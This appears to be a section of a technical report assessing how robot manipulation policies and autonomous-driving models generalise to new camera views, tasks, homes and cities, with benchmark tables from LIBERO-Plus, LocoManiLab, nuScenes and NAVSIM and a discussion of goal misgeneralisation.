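LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO's 40 tasks. Under the standard rules described in *DIVA* (2026), a policy trains only on the ordinary demonstrations and attempts each altered version once. Some versions move the camera to as much as twice its usual distance, swing it round the scene or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. Others change the table and wall textures, blur the image, reword the instruction, add objects or shift the target. The table gives success rates in per cent, from Fei and colleagues for the first two models and Liang and colleagues for the other two.

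| Change | π0 (2024) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | π0.5 (2025) | CogACT2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LIBERO) | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Camera | 13.8 | 56.4 | 78.4 | 91.1 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 73.6 | 93.0 |
| Wording of instruction | 58.8 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 99.4 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 95.9 |
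| Object layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 84.5 | 90.2 |
| All altered versions | 53.6 | 69.6 | 84.4 | 94.6 |

The two older models performed fairly well under new light and backgrounds but badly with a new camera position or starting pose. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) offers an explanation. Many policies express movements in coordinates fixed to the robot's surroundings. A cup in the middle of the image may be straight ahead of the arm when the camera is in its usual position, but well to the left of the arm once the camera has moved. The policy then needs a different command for the same position in the image. Changing the wallpaper doesn't affect which command goes with which position.

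A household robot carries its cameras with it, so all its views of the worktop change whenever it parks in a slightly different place. This is probably part of why Zheng and colleagues' policies were so sensitive to position.

CogACT2 expresses movements in the main camera's own coordinates. Its pretraining also includes millions of still images to which software adds a robot, varying the arm pose and camera position. Both choices probably contribute to its high scores. Liang and colleagues did not tailor the pretraining data to LIBERO.

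A policy that copes with one kind of change may still fail under another. When Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent under camera changes, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent under changes of starting pose. By contrast, the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 96.2 per cent of attempts from a new starting pose, but only 60.9 per cent with a new camera view and 58.4 per cent with a new layout.

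Changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Two independent changes that leave 60 and 50 per cent of successes intact on their own should leave 30 per cent together. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, such as new lighting and a new camera angle, and consistently found less success than independence predicts. This suggests that a developer who films a kitchen with one factor changed at a time can't rely on the policy to handle the combinations.

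The newest models do much worse on LIBERO-PRO than on LIBERO-Plus. CogACT2 succeeds in 98.9 per cent of attempts with a reworded instruction and 87.7 per cent with restyled objects, but only 32.7 per cent when the objects move to new places and 33.5 per cent when the instruction asks for a different task. Those were still the highest scores among the 12 models that Liang and colleagues compared. CogACT2 scores 90.2 per cent in LIBERO-Plus's layout category, but many of the versions in that category only add distracting objects, so a model can score well there and still fail to find a kettle that someone has moved.

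### Doing the wrong thing well

A robot that reaches for the right cup but drops it fails because it lacks skill. Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which a system remains skilful in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

The best-known example is an experiment that Langosco, Koch and colleagues published in 2022, using CoinRun, one of the Procgen video games. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to run and jump through levels, rewarding it for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far end of the level, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

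Something similar may happen when a robot receives a new instruction in a familiar scene. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the part of LIBERO-PRO that tests this, in which π0.5 falls from 96.9 per cent on the original tasks to 0.75 per cent because it tends to carry out the task it learned in that scene. Liang and colleagues report 25.3 per cent for π0.5 on the same type of change. It is unclear why the figures differ so much, but the model usually fails in both cases.

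It is harder to show that π0.5 has the wrong goal rather than that it is just repeating a memorised movement. A tester could keep the new instruction and also move the object from the old task. The robot would be pursuing the old goal if it followed the object to its new place, and replaying a movement if it reached for the spot where the object used to be. In Zhou and colleagues' tests the gripper closed on air, which suggests replay, at least for some models. Replay is a less likely explanation in the CoinRun experiment, because the agent had to find its way through levels it had never played.

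The other model in the comparison is a general-purpose reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, which Tang and colleagues trained by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. Before each move it processes the camera images, reasons in text and outputs the next gripper position. It succeeds in 74.4 per cent of the original LIBERO attempts, well below π0.5's rate, but still succeeds in 57.4 per cent when the task changes and 57.5 per cent when objects swap places.

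Reasoning probably helps, since cutting it short lowered the model's success rate on the original tasks to 21.9 per cent. But the model is also about eight times the size of π0.5 and was trained differently, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning also takes about 4.3 seconds per move, even on fast hardware, which may be acceptable for putting away tins but not for catching a falling one or steering a car.

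The distinction between incompetence and a wrong goal matters because a wrong goal can be harder for people nearby to notice. A household will notice a dropped cup at once, but may not notice that the robot has neatly filled the pill box with last month's prescription. Similarly, a car whose training routes nearly always followed the main flow of traffic might learn to follow that flow. In a new city it could then drive smoothly past its turning, and a passenger would have little reason to suspect a fault until the car was on the wrong road.

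The two failures also need different remedies. More practice at gripping should help a robot that drops cups, but the robot that fills the pill box wrongly would only get better at carrying out the same mistake. It needs training examples in which the old prescription and the right one are both on the table and the instruction determines which one to use.

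## How well do household robots work in homes they have never seen?

Most of the failures described above happened in simulation or on a laboratory bench. Since 2023, developers have also tested robots in real homes where they had collected no data. The robots have often managed familiar chores, but they do worse when the task is also new. In a simulated test from October 2026, the leading policy's success rate fell by more than two-thirds on new tasks.

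### Early trials in homes

In *On Bringing Robots Home*, Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023) describe Dobb-E, a system that learns each task in the home where it will do it. They first trained a vision network on 13 hours of demonstrations, recorded in 22 New York homes with a hand-held tool made from cheap parts and an iPhone. For each task in a new home, a person gave five minutes of demonstrations and the system then trained for fifteen minutes. Dobb-E controlled a Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and succeeded 81 per cent of the time on 109 tasks in 10 homes. Strong shadows and demonstrations of uneven quality by non-experts caused problems that laboratory tests tend to miss.

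Once somebody has demonstrated a task in a home, the home is no longer unseen in the sense used here. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well a robot learns a task in a new home in twenty minutes.

Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024), in *OK-Robot*, replaced the demonstrations with a scan and did not train any part of the system on the new home. A person films a room with an iPhone for less than a minute, and software turns the film into a map of five-centimetre cubes. Each cube stores a list of numbers representing what is there. When someone asks for a mug, the software converts the word into the same kind of list and finds the cube that matches it best. The robot drives there, a pretrained model generates possible grips, and the robot uses the best one that falls on the mug.

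Liu and colleagues tested OK-Robot in 10 homes, using objects they found in each home that fitted its gripper. The robot picked up an object and dropped it somewhere else in 58.5 per cent of 171 attempts. The rate rose to 82.4 per cent after they tidied the rooms, improved the wording of the requests and left out objects that were too large, see-through or slippery. Much of that gain came from making the test easier, so 58.5 per cent is the better guide to an ordinary home. OK-Robot also cannot detect when a step has failed, and it does not update its map after the scan.

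In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) trained a separate policy for each of five tasks: opening cabinet doors, opening drawers, picking up tissues, picking up paper bags and standing fallen bottles upright. Most of the policies learned from about 1,000 demonstrations in about 40 places. They then tested the robot in 25 new settings, without local demonstrations or a scan. Over ten trials in each setting, it succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time with a single try.

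The team then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images, to check pictures from each attempt. When GPT-4o detected a failure, the robot reset itself and tried again, up to ten times, which raised the success rate to 90 per cent. If each try had an independent 74.4 per cent chance of success, two tries would give 93.4 per cent (1 − 0.256²) and ten would give almost 100. So some failures must have recurred on retries, or GPT-4o must have missed them.

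Etukuru and colleagues' 90 per cent success rate is hard to compare with OK-Robot's 58.5 per cent. They started their robot facing the drawer or bag, and left out doors and drawers with knobs, which it could not open. They also bought new furniture to create some of the test settings. OK-Robot had to find each object before gripping it, and nobody had chosen the objects in advance.

### One command, many subtasks

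Clearing up a kitchen takes many short actions in a sensible order. As described earlier, π0.5 handles this by writing a subtask in words and then producing a second of movement. Physical Intelligence expresses the two steps as a product. If ℓ is the command, o the camera images and joint positions, ℓ̂ the subtask and a the movement, then

**π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, ℓ̂)**

Here π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) is the probability of choosing a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", given the command and the scene. π(a | o, ℓ̂) is the probability of a movement, given that subtask and the scene. The movement term does not include the command, so the command can affect the arms only through the subtask. If the command is to put the dishes in the sink and the model generates the subtask "pick up the vase", the arms will try to pick up the vase.

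The same network chooses both subtasks and movements. It uses four cameras to choose subtasks, one facing forwards, one facing backwards and one on each wrist, and all but the rear camera to choose movements. It sets target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheels, 50 times a second. No separate software plans a path or checks for collisions, so whether the robot avoids a vase depends on what the network has learned.

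Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 in two phases. The first combined five sources:

- the 400 hours of housework by wheeled robots
- recordings from arms fixed to surfaces in homes
- laboratory recordings from many kinds of robot, with tasks from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans
- labels that divide long tasks into subtasks
- images from the web with captions, questions and answers, or marked objects

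Examples of the wheeled robots doing housework made up only a small share of the data in this phase, although they most closely matched the tests. In the second phase, the company dropped the laboratory recordings and kept only successful attempts below a set length. It also added examples in which an expert talked the robot through a chore, one subtask at a time.

### Trials in three homes

Physical Intelligence tested the finished model in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to put dishes in the sink, put an item in a drawer and put clothes in a laundry basket. It tried each task ten times in each home, for a total of about 90 trials. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The company reports consistent success in all three homes.

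The training data included all of these tasks, so the trials tested known chores in new homes. A buyer would want to know how well a robot does ordinary chores in a new home, but three homes are very few to judge from.

The results are progress scores, which give credit for unfinished work:

| Task | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Four dishes into the sink | 1 for picking up each dish, 1 for placing it in the sink | 8 |
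| Item into a drawer | 1 each for picking it up, opening the drawer, putting it in and closing the drawer | 4 |
| Clothing into a basket | 1 for reaching and picking it up, 1 for placing it in or on the basket, 1 if it is fully inside | 3 |
| Making a bed (mock bedrooms only) | 1 for the blanket, 1 for each of two pillows, 1 each for a very neat blanket and very neat pillows | 5 |

A robot that put the item in the drawer every time but never closed it would score 75 per cent without completing the task once. A robot that picked up all four dishes but dropped two on the way to the sink would also score 75 per cent. The scheme deducts no points for knocking over a glass or scratching a cupboard. A progress score is therefore weak evidence of whether a household could leave the robot unsupervised.

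### More training places

To compare models, Physical Intelligence built mock kitchens and bedrooms where it could repeat the same trials. One experiment compared versions whose training data from wheeled robots covered 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 places. Every version trained for the same number of steps on the same number of distinct samples, so the amount of data did not change with the number of places. Average progress on the four chores generally rose with the number of places.

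The version trained on 104 places roughly matched a control trained on the test homes. Both models attempted the same chores in the same rooms, so differences between rooms could not favour either of them. The generalisation gap lacks this advantage, and will look too small if the unseen kitchens happen to be easier than the training kitchens. However, each model had only about 40 trials, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

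A model trained on the wheeled robots' data from all 104 places, but without the other sources, scored significantly lower than the full version, so variety in that data was not enough by itself.

The company also tested whether the robot would move the right object. In two unseen kitchens, the testers told it to put one of five objects in a drawer or sink. They placed that object further away than the other four, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20 per cent of the time. The robot chose correctly more often and completed more of the moves when it had been trained in more places. It improved faster with types of object from its training data than with new types.

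### What the other data contributed

To find out which sources of training data mattered, Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 that each left out one source. The table gives percentages for the five-object test. The new types of object were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and a pair of safety goggles.

| Training data | Familiar types: right object chosen | Familiar types: move completed | New types: right object chosen | New types: move completed |
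|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| No web data | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| No laboratory data | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| No fixed arms in homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

Training on web data raised the success rate with new types of object from 74 to 94 per cent but made almost no difference with familiar types. This is consistent with the model learning from pictures and captions what a funnel looks like, even if no robot in the training data ever picked one up.

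The recordings from fixed arms in homes mattered even more. Without them, the robot chose the right new object 33 per cent of the time, not far above the 20 per cent expected if it ignored the instruction. Those recordings came from a different kind of robot, so developers can apparently learn a lot about unfamiliar homes using equipment that is easier to carry into them.

The full model scored higher with new types of object, but that test used only the drawer, while the other average also included objects that went into the sink. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that unfamiliar objects are easier.

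Leaving either the laboratory recordings or the fixed-arm recordings out of training significantly lowered progress on the four full chores, but leaving out the web data made no significant difference. Most chores involve common objects, so the result may seldom depend on recognising a rare one.

Physical Intelligence also tested different ways of choosing the robot's subtasks. π0.5 did best when it chose them itself, better even than when a human expert chose them. It did worst when GPT-4, which had no training on robot data, chose from a list of common subtasks. The company thinks that π0.5 had learned to pick subtasks that help its own movements succeed, and that an outside model would lack the information to do this.

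The second-best version had trained on subtask labels but did not write subtasks while working, which suggests that much of the value of subtasks comes from training on them. Examples in which experts talked the robot through chores made up only about 11 per cent of the wheeled robots' subtask examples, but progress fell significantly without them.

### What went wrong

π0.5 sometimes failed because a drawer handle was unfamiliar or a cabinet was physically hard for the robot to open. In other cases, the robot's arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. The robot also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

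Physical Intelligence attributes the drawer problem to the system that chooses subtasks, which it says is easily distracted. Short memory may also contribute, since a robot that has no record of opening a drawer must choose its next step from the current images. The company says short memory limits the robot on tasks that involve moving between rooms or remembering where things are.

More training could help with some of these failures more than others. Recordings of more kinds of handle might teach the robot to use them. But training won't help it open a cabinet door that is too heavy for its arm, so a buyer would need to find out whether the robot can move their doors before relying on it.

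### What π0.7 added

The company's newer model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), learns from poor attempts as well as good ones. A policy that simply imitates such a mixture learns to average good and bad behaviour. To avoid this, the team labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

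To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained models to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of their recordings, or all of them. With the labels, performance kept improving as they added worse recordings, but without the labels it could decline. This is useful for housework because failed attempts in unfamiliar kitchens are easy to collect, and developers would otherwise have to discard many of them.

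π0.7 can also receive a picture of what the scene should look like when the current subtask is finished, such as a fridge with its door open. A separate image-generating model draws a new picture every four seconds or whenever the subtask changes. This model knows about many objects and scenes from the web, which may help where the robot recordings are thin. It needs about 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors to draw each set of pictures, and π0.7 itself uses another. A home robot of this kind would probably have to send its camera images to a computer elsewhere.

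π0.7 receives several seconds of earlier images too. This should help when an arm briefly hides a spill, but it won't help the robot remember where a family keeps its mugs.

The test closest to ordinary use took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Ai and colleagues set up 14 scenarios, each a series of three to six instructions for tidying, using furniture or cleaning up spills. They measured the share of instructions the robot carried out correctly. π0.7 achieved a high share overall, significantly higher than π0.5 and the intermediate model, π0.6.

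In other trials, testers told π0.7 to do the opposite of what its training data showed. The recordings showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, but π0.7 was told to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. A policy that acts on the scene and ignores the words, like the one that kept reaching for the alphabet soup, would still sort them the usual way. π0.7 followed the reversed instruction much better than its predecessors did. When told to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of its training, it relied heavily on the generated pictures.

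Ai and colleagues report that robots often succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from the training data, but 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or on known tasks that the particular robot has never done. These figures don't measure success rates in new homes, but they suggest that a household should expect noticeably more failures when it asks for something unusual.

Part of that shortfall comes from the difficulty of the tasks. In one trial, π0.7 had to fold a shirt with two heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced operators who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them.

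Training on varied tasks seems to have helped robots with new ones. Ai and colleagues trained one version of their model without the 20 per cent of their data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20 per cent. The first version did significantly worse on short tasks for which they had deliberately collected no data.

### The air fryer

Longer tasks were harder. In one trial described in *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, the robot received only the instruction to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it did only part of the task.

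The robot did much better when a person coached it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Its arms could therefore make most of the necessary movements, but it could not reliably choose the next one. The same coaching helped π0.5 and π0.6 much less because they were worse at following unfamiliar instructions.

Ai and colleagues then used the coach's instructions to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks. Across five tasks, the robot working alone performed about as well as it had with coaching, with no new demonstrations of movement. This resembles Dobb-E's five-minute lesson, except that the teacher talks instead of guiding a gripper. In a real home, this training would adapt the robot after it arrives, so on the first day a family would still have to stand beside it and give it each step of a task such as loading the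 air fryer.

The air fryer test also shows how hard it is to establish that a task is new. Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of loading an air fryer, but after a long search it found two recordings of a robot closing one in a home, and related examples in the DROID recordings. The company argues that these look quite different from the test and that π0.7 must have combined skills from several sources.

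That is plausible, since a robot does not learn to put a potato in an air fryer by closing one. But Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain related skills under other labels, which makes it difficult to say which tasks are truly unseen. A search tool like the one Gao, Sadigh and colleagues built could make checking for such skills more systematic. Developers can more easily establish that a home is unseen, by comparing its address with a list of the places where they recorded data.

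### Measured trials and videos

The announcements of π0.5 and π0.7 combine measured trials with videos, and some of the most impressive results appear mainly in the videos. The company filmed π0.5 doing long cleaning jobs in new homes and says the model can clean a whole kitchen or bedroom in 10 to 15 minutes, but the chores the company scored in the three homes were shorter. Other videos show people interfering with the robot while it works, without a count of how often it recovers.

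A video of a robot doing a chore shows that it succeeded at least once, provided that nobody controlled it remotely, as people do with Tau Robotics' cleaning robot. Viewers cannot work out the success rate unless they know how many attempts the company made. If a robot finishes a chore in 30 per cent of attempts, a team that films ten independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of filming at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Physical Intelligence partly addresses this problem by publishing examples of π0.5's failures from its measured trials alongside the successes.

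The same applies to the bare instruction for the air fryer. The announcement describes one partial attempt, which shows that the robot could make some progress on an unfamiliar task. One attempt is not enough to estimate how often the robot would get further if it tried again.

In all the trials described so far in this section, the developers chose the homes and tasks themselves. This lets them make many small decisions that can favour their own robot, such as leaving out drawers with knobs, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

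### New tasks in simulated homes

In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested policies built by other groups. The main trials simulated a humanoid robot in 13 kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms, bathrooms and offices. They retrained 12 policies on demonstrations of 50 single-step tasks and, separately, 50 multi-step tasks. They counted only completed tasks as successes, so a robot that left open a drawer it should have closed would get no credit.

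The table gives success rates in per cent for the three policies with the highest overall scores: XR-1 from the Chinese company Xiaomi, DM0.5 from the robotics company Dexmal, and π0.5, which came third. The second row averages the results for single-step and multi-step tasks under the strongest changes to lighting, textures, cameras and clutter.

| Test | XR-1 | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, familiar scenes | 80.2 | 77.9 | 67.7 |
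| The same with strong visual changes | 55.0 | 62.8 | 56.5 |
| New tasks, familiar scenes | 25.2 | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| New tasks, new scenes | 8.2 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

New tasks reduced performance far more than visual changes did. XR-1 lost about 25 percentage points under the strongest visual changes and 55 points on new tasks in familiar scenes. The other two policies show the same pattern. A robot that copes with unfamiliar wallpaper and lamps may therefore still fail at a chore that nobody has demonstrated.

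Every task in LocoManiLab's new scenes was also new, so the results cannot show how much of the fall comes from the scene alone. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, tested familiar tasks in its three new homes. LocoManiLab's new-scene results also come from only 11 tasks with ten trials each, so XR-1's 8.2 per cent is 9 successes in 110 trials, and DM0.5's 15.5 per cent is 17.

The scores for multi-step tasks also suggest that the choice of tasks had a large effect. DM0.5 completed 34.0 per cent of these attempts in new scenes, compared with 16.8 per cent in familiar ones, and π0.5 completed 24.0 per cent compared with 13.6 per cent. The five multi-step tasks in new scenes were probably easier than average, since an unfamiliar room is unlikely to make a robot twice as capable. On the six single-step tasks in new scenes, XR-1 and DM0.5 failed in all 60 attempts, and π0.5 succeeded once.

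π0.5's 11.8 per cent looks very different from the consistent success that its makers reported in real homes, but the two tests have little in common. In the real homes the robot did chores from its training data, on wheels and with partial credit. In LocoManiLab it had to control a humanoid with legs and do tasks that it had never practised. It had also retrained on demonstrations from a small number of simulated rooms, which may have weakened some of what it learned from about 100 real homes. The low score is better evidence about new tasks on a new body than about new homes. Wang, Han and colleagues did not test π0.7.

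Three of the policies also controlled a physical humanoid to open a fridge, carry a cup from a shelf to a desk and handle a box on a conveyor. XR-1 succeeded in 70.0 per cent of its 30 trials, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 in 53.3 per cent and Fast-WAM in 46.7 per cent. These rates are for tasks the policies had already been trained on, with 50 demonstrations of each task on the physical robot.

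## How well do driving models carry over to a new city?

Driving models usually do worse in a city they were not trained on, but estimates of the drop range from almost nothing to a tenfold increase in error. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. Some compare a planned path with a recorded one, while others simulate the driving. In the most popular datasets, a model can also be trained and tested on the same streets.

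### What changes between cities

London has no street grid. According to a Wayve representative quoted in City AM's *Wayve*, it also has 20 times as much "dynamic construction" as San Francisco and ten times as many pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Signs, signals and driving customs, such as whether drivers let a car merge, also differ between cities. Weather varies within a city too, but a model trained only in Singapore has no examples of snow in its training data.

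A detailed map removes some of these differences. It shows where the lanes run and which way traffic flows, so the car does not have to work out the shape of a junction hidden behind a lorry. But the car must know its exact position on the map, and somebody has to keep the map up to date. The map also does not show fog or how readily people step into the road.

A policy also has to learn to use the map. Wang and colleagues' Boston policy received the nearby lanes and road edges when it drove in simulated Singapore, but it still failed in 57.7 per cent of scenes. It left the road in 36.0 per cent, hit another vehicle in 3.9 per cent and ran out of time in 20.5 per cent. The policies that Wu and colleagues trained by self-play on randomised traffic lost almost no performance in a new city. Even a policy trained only on five invented towns from the CARLA simulator averaged 0.720 for realism,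 compared with 0.731 for the best policy.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the score depended far more on the test city than on the training city. On a measure of safety, every policy scored poorly in Las Vegas, including the one trained there. The average was 0.544, compared with more than 0.8 in the other cities. A low score in a new city may therefore mean only that the city is hard. It can also reflect a bad map. The converted maps of Boston and Pittsburgh had such poor road edges that the test often marked human drivers as off the road.

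### The same streets in training and in tests

Many results on new cities use nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 short drives covering roughly five square kilometres of Boston and Singapore. Its creators divided the drives into training and test sets by time rather than by place. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that 85.5 per cent of the test samples lie within five metres of a training sample, compared with 41.9 per cent in Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that 85 per cent of the ground area in nuScenes' validation set also appears in its training set.

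Lilja and colleagues redivided two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, so that the training and test sets shared almost no streets. They then retrained models that draw lane lines, road edges and crossings from sensor data. The score of the best camera-only model on nuScenes, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on a 100-point accuracy scale. On Argoverse 2, its score fell from 65.3 to 55.2. Another model, trained on the original sets, had drawn a side road that was not visible in any of its camera images, presumably because it had memorised the street.

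Extra data can make a model's weakness on new streets harder to notice. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its accuracy rose by up to 24.9 points on the original sets but by at most 0.7 points when the test streets were separate from the training streets. In their harder test, meant to use separate cities, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. However, the nuScenes training data always included at least one district of Singapore and the test used other districts, so the city was not strictly unseen.

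A model can draw a poor map and still drive well, so driving has to be tested separately. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, studied NAVSIM, a standard benchmark built from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They found that 89.6 per cent of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene.

NAVSIM scores a planned path with a formula:

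**score = NC × DAC × (5 × (EP + TTC) + 2 × C) ÷ 12**

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on drivable ground. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap, and C measures comfort. A car that makes 80 per cent of the possible progress and does everything else perfectly scores (5 × 1.8 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.92, usually written as 92. If the car leaves drivable ground, DAC is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

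Poh and colleagues divided the four cities into separate training and test areas, which cut the overlap to 0.2 per cent. They then trained each model once on the original training set and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. For most of these scenes, the original version had trained on another drive down the same street.

| Model | Original training set | Separate streets | Loss |
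|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar, a laser scanner) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or lidar) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion as input and has no way to identify a street, so its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the two training sets differ in other ways. Any loss beyond that in other models seems to come from memory of particular streets. For DiffusionDrive, the difference between the two versions was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within five metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The share of scenes in which it scored zero rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent.

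Driving models can memorise streets without being trained to draw maps. DiffusionDrive is normally trained to draw a map as well as to drive, but removing the map task left its drop in performance in a new city about the same.

Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the original training data. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser then lost about 11 points on scenes in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Earlier in 2026, Löwens, Funke and Condurache ran a similar experiment with DrivoR, found no drop and concluded that memory was an unlikely explanation for good driving scores. They used a different model, and their test included computer-generated views from positions off the recorded path, where remembering a street may help less. Poh and colleagues leave open whether memory matters with generated views. On recorded scenes, it is hard to think of a reason other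 than memory why the loss would be concentrated on the streets removed from the training data.

Memorising the streets helps a driving model if the car stays in one city, and the developer has no reason to remove that memory. But it also raises the model's test scores in that city, so a buyer who uses them to predict how well the car will drive elsewhere will expect too much.

Testing a model on a different dataset does not necessarily test it in a new city, because two datasets can cover the same cities. The planner in *GeoWAM* (2026) learned to drive only from NAVSIM and then planned paths on nuScenes with an average error of 0.89 metres, lower than that of planners trained on nuScenes itself. This is a strong result on unfamiliar recordings, but both datasets include Boston and Singapore.

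### Trained in one city, tested in another

nuScenes can provide a stricter test if a model trains only in Boston and drives only in Singapore, or the reverse. *CityGen* (2026) proposes the Singapore-to-Boston version as a standard benchmark. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran both directions to find out whether the image encoder affects the result. The encoder is the part of a driving model that turns camera images into lists of numbers for the planner.

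Supervised encoders learn from labelled pictures, here from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects. Self-supervised encoders need no labels. One type, MAE, learns by filling in the missing pixels of a partly hidden picture. I-JEPA predicts a numerical summary of the hidden part instead, and DINOv2 learns to give similar summaries to different views of one picture. Naeinian and colleagues attached each encoder to the same planner, LAW. They pretrained some of the self-supervised encoders on ImageNet and others on nuScenes' driving images, using either square or wide pictures.

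The nuScenes test was open-loop. For 5 of the 19 encoders, the table shows the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's over three seconds. The figure in brackets is the percentage of planned paths that hit something.

| Encoder and pretraining | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, supervised, ImageNet | 0.87 (0.58) | 1.11 (0.62) | 0.60 (0.32) | 5.86 (6.19) |
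| I-JEPA, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.73 (0.37) | 5.60 (3.49) | 0.59 (0.29) | 3.61 (5.00) |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, square, fine-tuned | 0.73 (0.46) | 0.62 (0.25) | 0.63 (0.31) | 3.93 (3.22) |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide, frozen | 2.50 (3.74) | 3.50 (6.53) | 0.79 (0.65) | 0.95 (0.49) |
| MAE, nuScenes, wide, fine-tuned | 1.65 (1.35) | 2.92 (3.68) | 0.84 (0.46) | 3.50 (5.57) |

With the supervised encoder, moving from Boston to Singapore multiplied the error by almost 10 and the collision rate by 19. With the frozen wide I-JEPA encoder, the error grew by only a fifth and the collision rate fell. Naeinian and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining on driving images substantially narrows the performance gap between cities.

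The evidence that some driving models carry over well to a new city is weaker than the headline figures make it look. Of the 12 encoders pretrained on nuScenes, only the two wide I-JEPA versions had errors below 3.5 metres in Singapore. Those two did badly when trained in Singapore, even when tested there. Each result comes from a single training run, so luck may have played a large part. The paper also gives two Boston errors for the best encoder, 0.79 metres in the main table and 1.38 metres in the supplement.

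The paper also does not state whether the encoders' pretraining data excluded the target city. If the data included Singapore, the encoder had already processed images of it, and only the planner was new to the city. Pretraining was not always necessary. When trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, a large encoder that started from random weights had an error of 0.68 metres, much lower than the supervised encoder's.

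Other planners trained in Boston have made much smaller errors in Singapore. SparseDrive's error, as noted earlier, was between 1.06 and 1.32 metres. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, found 0.90 metres for a small version of SparseDrive and 1.25 for another planner, VAD. The supervised model's path was also 3.55 metres off after one second. A car heading for the wrong lane can hardly move that far sideways in a second, so the planner had probably misjudged its speed as well. The tenfold increase is best read as a failure of that one model rather than the usual effect of moving to a new city.

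### Four cities and two sides of the road

Naeinian and colleagues ran a second test on NAVSIM, which they describe as closed-loop. The model plans once from recorded images, and the simulator moves the car along that plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model never receives images that result from its own driving, so it cannot correct mistakes. By this report's definitions, NAVSIM is between an open-loop and a closed-loop test.

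The next table shows how TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, scores with a supervised encoder. Each row is a training city and each column is a test city.

| Trained in | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
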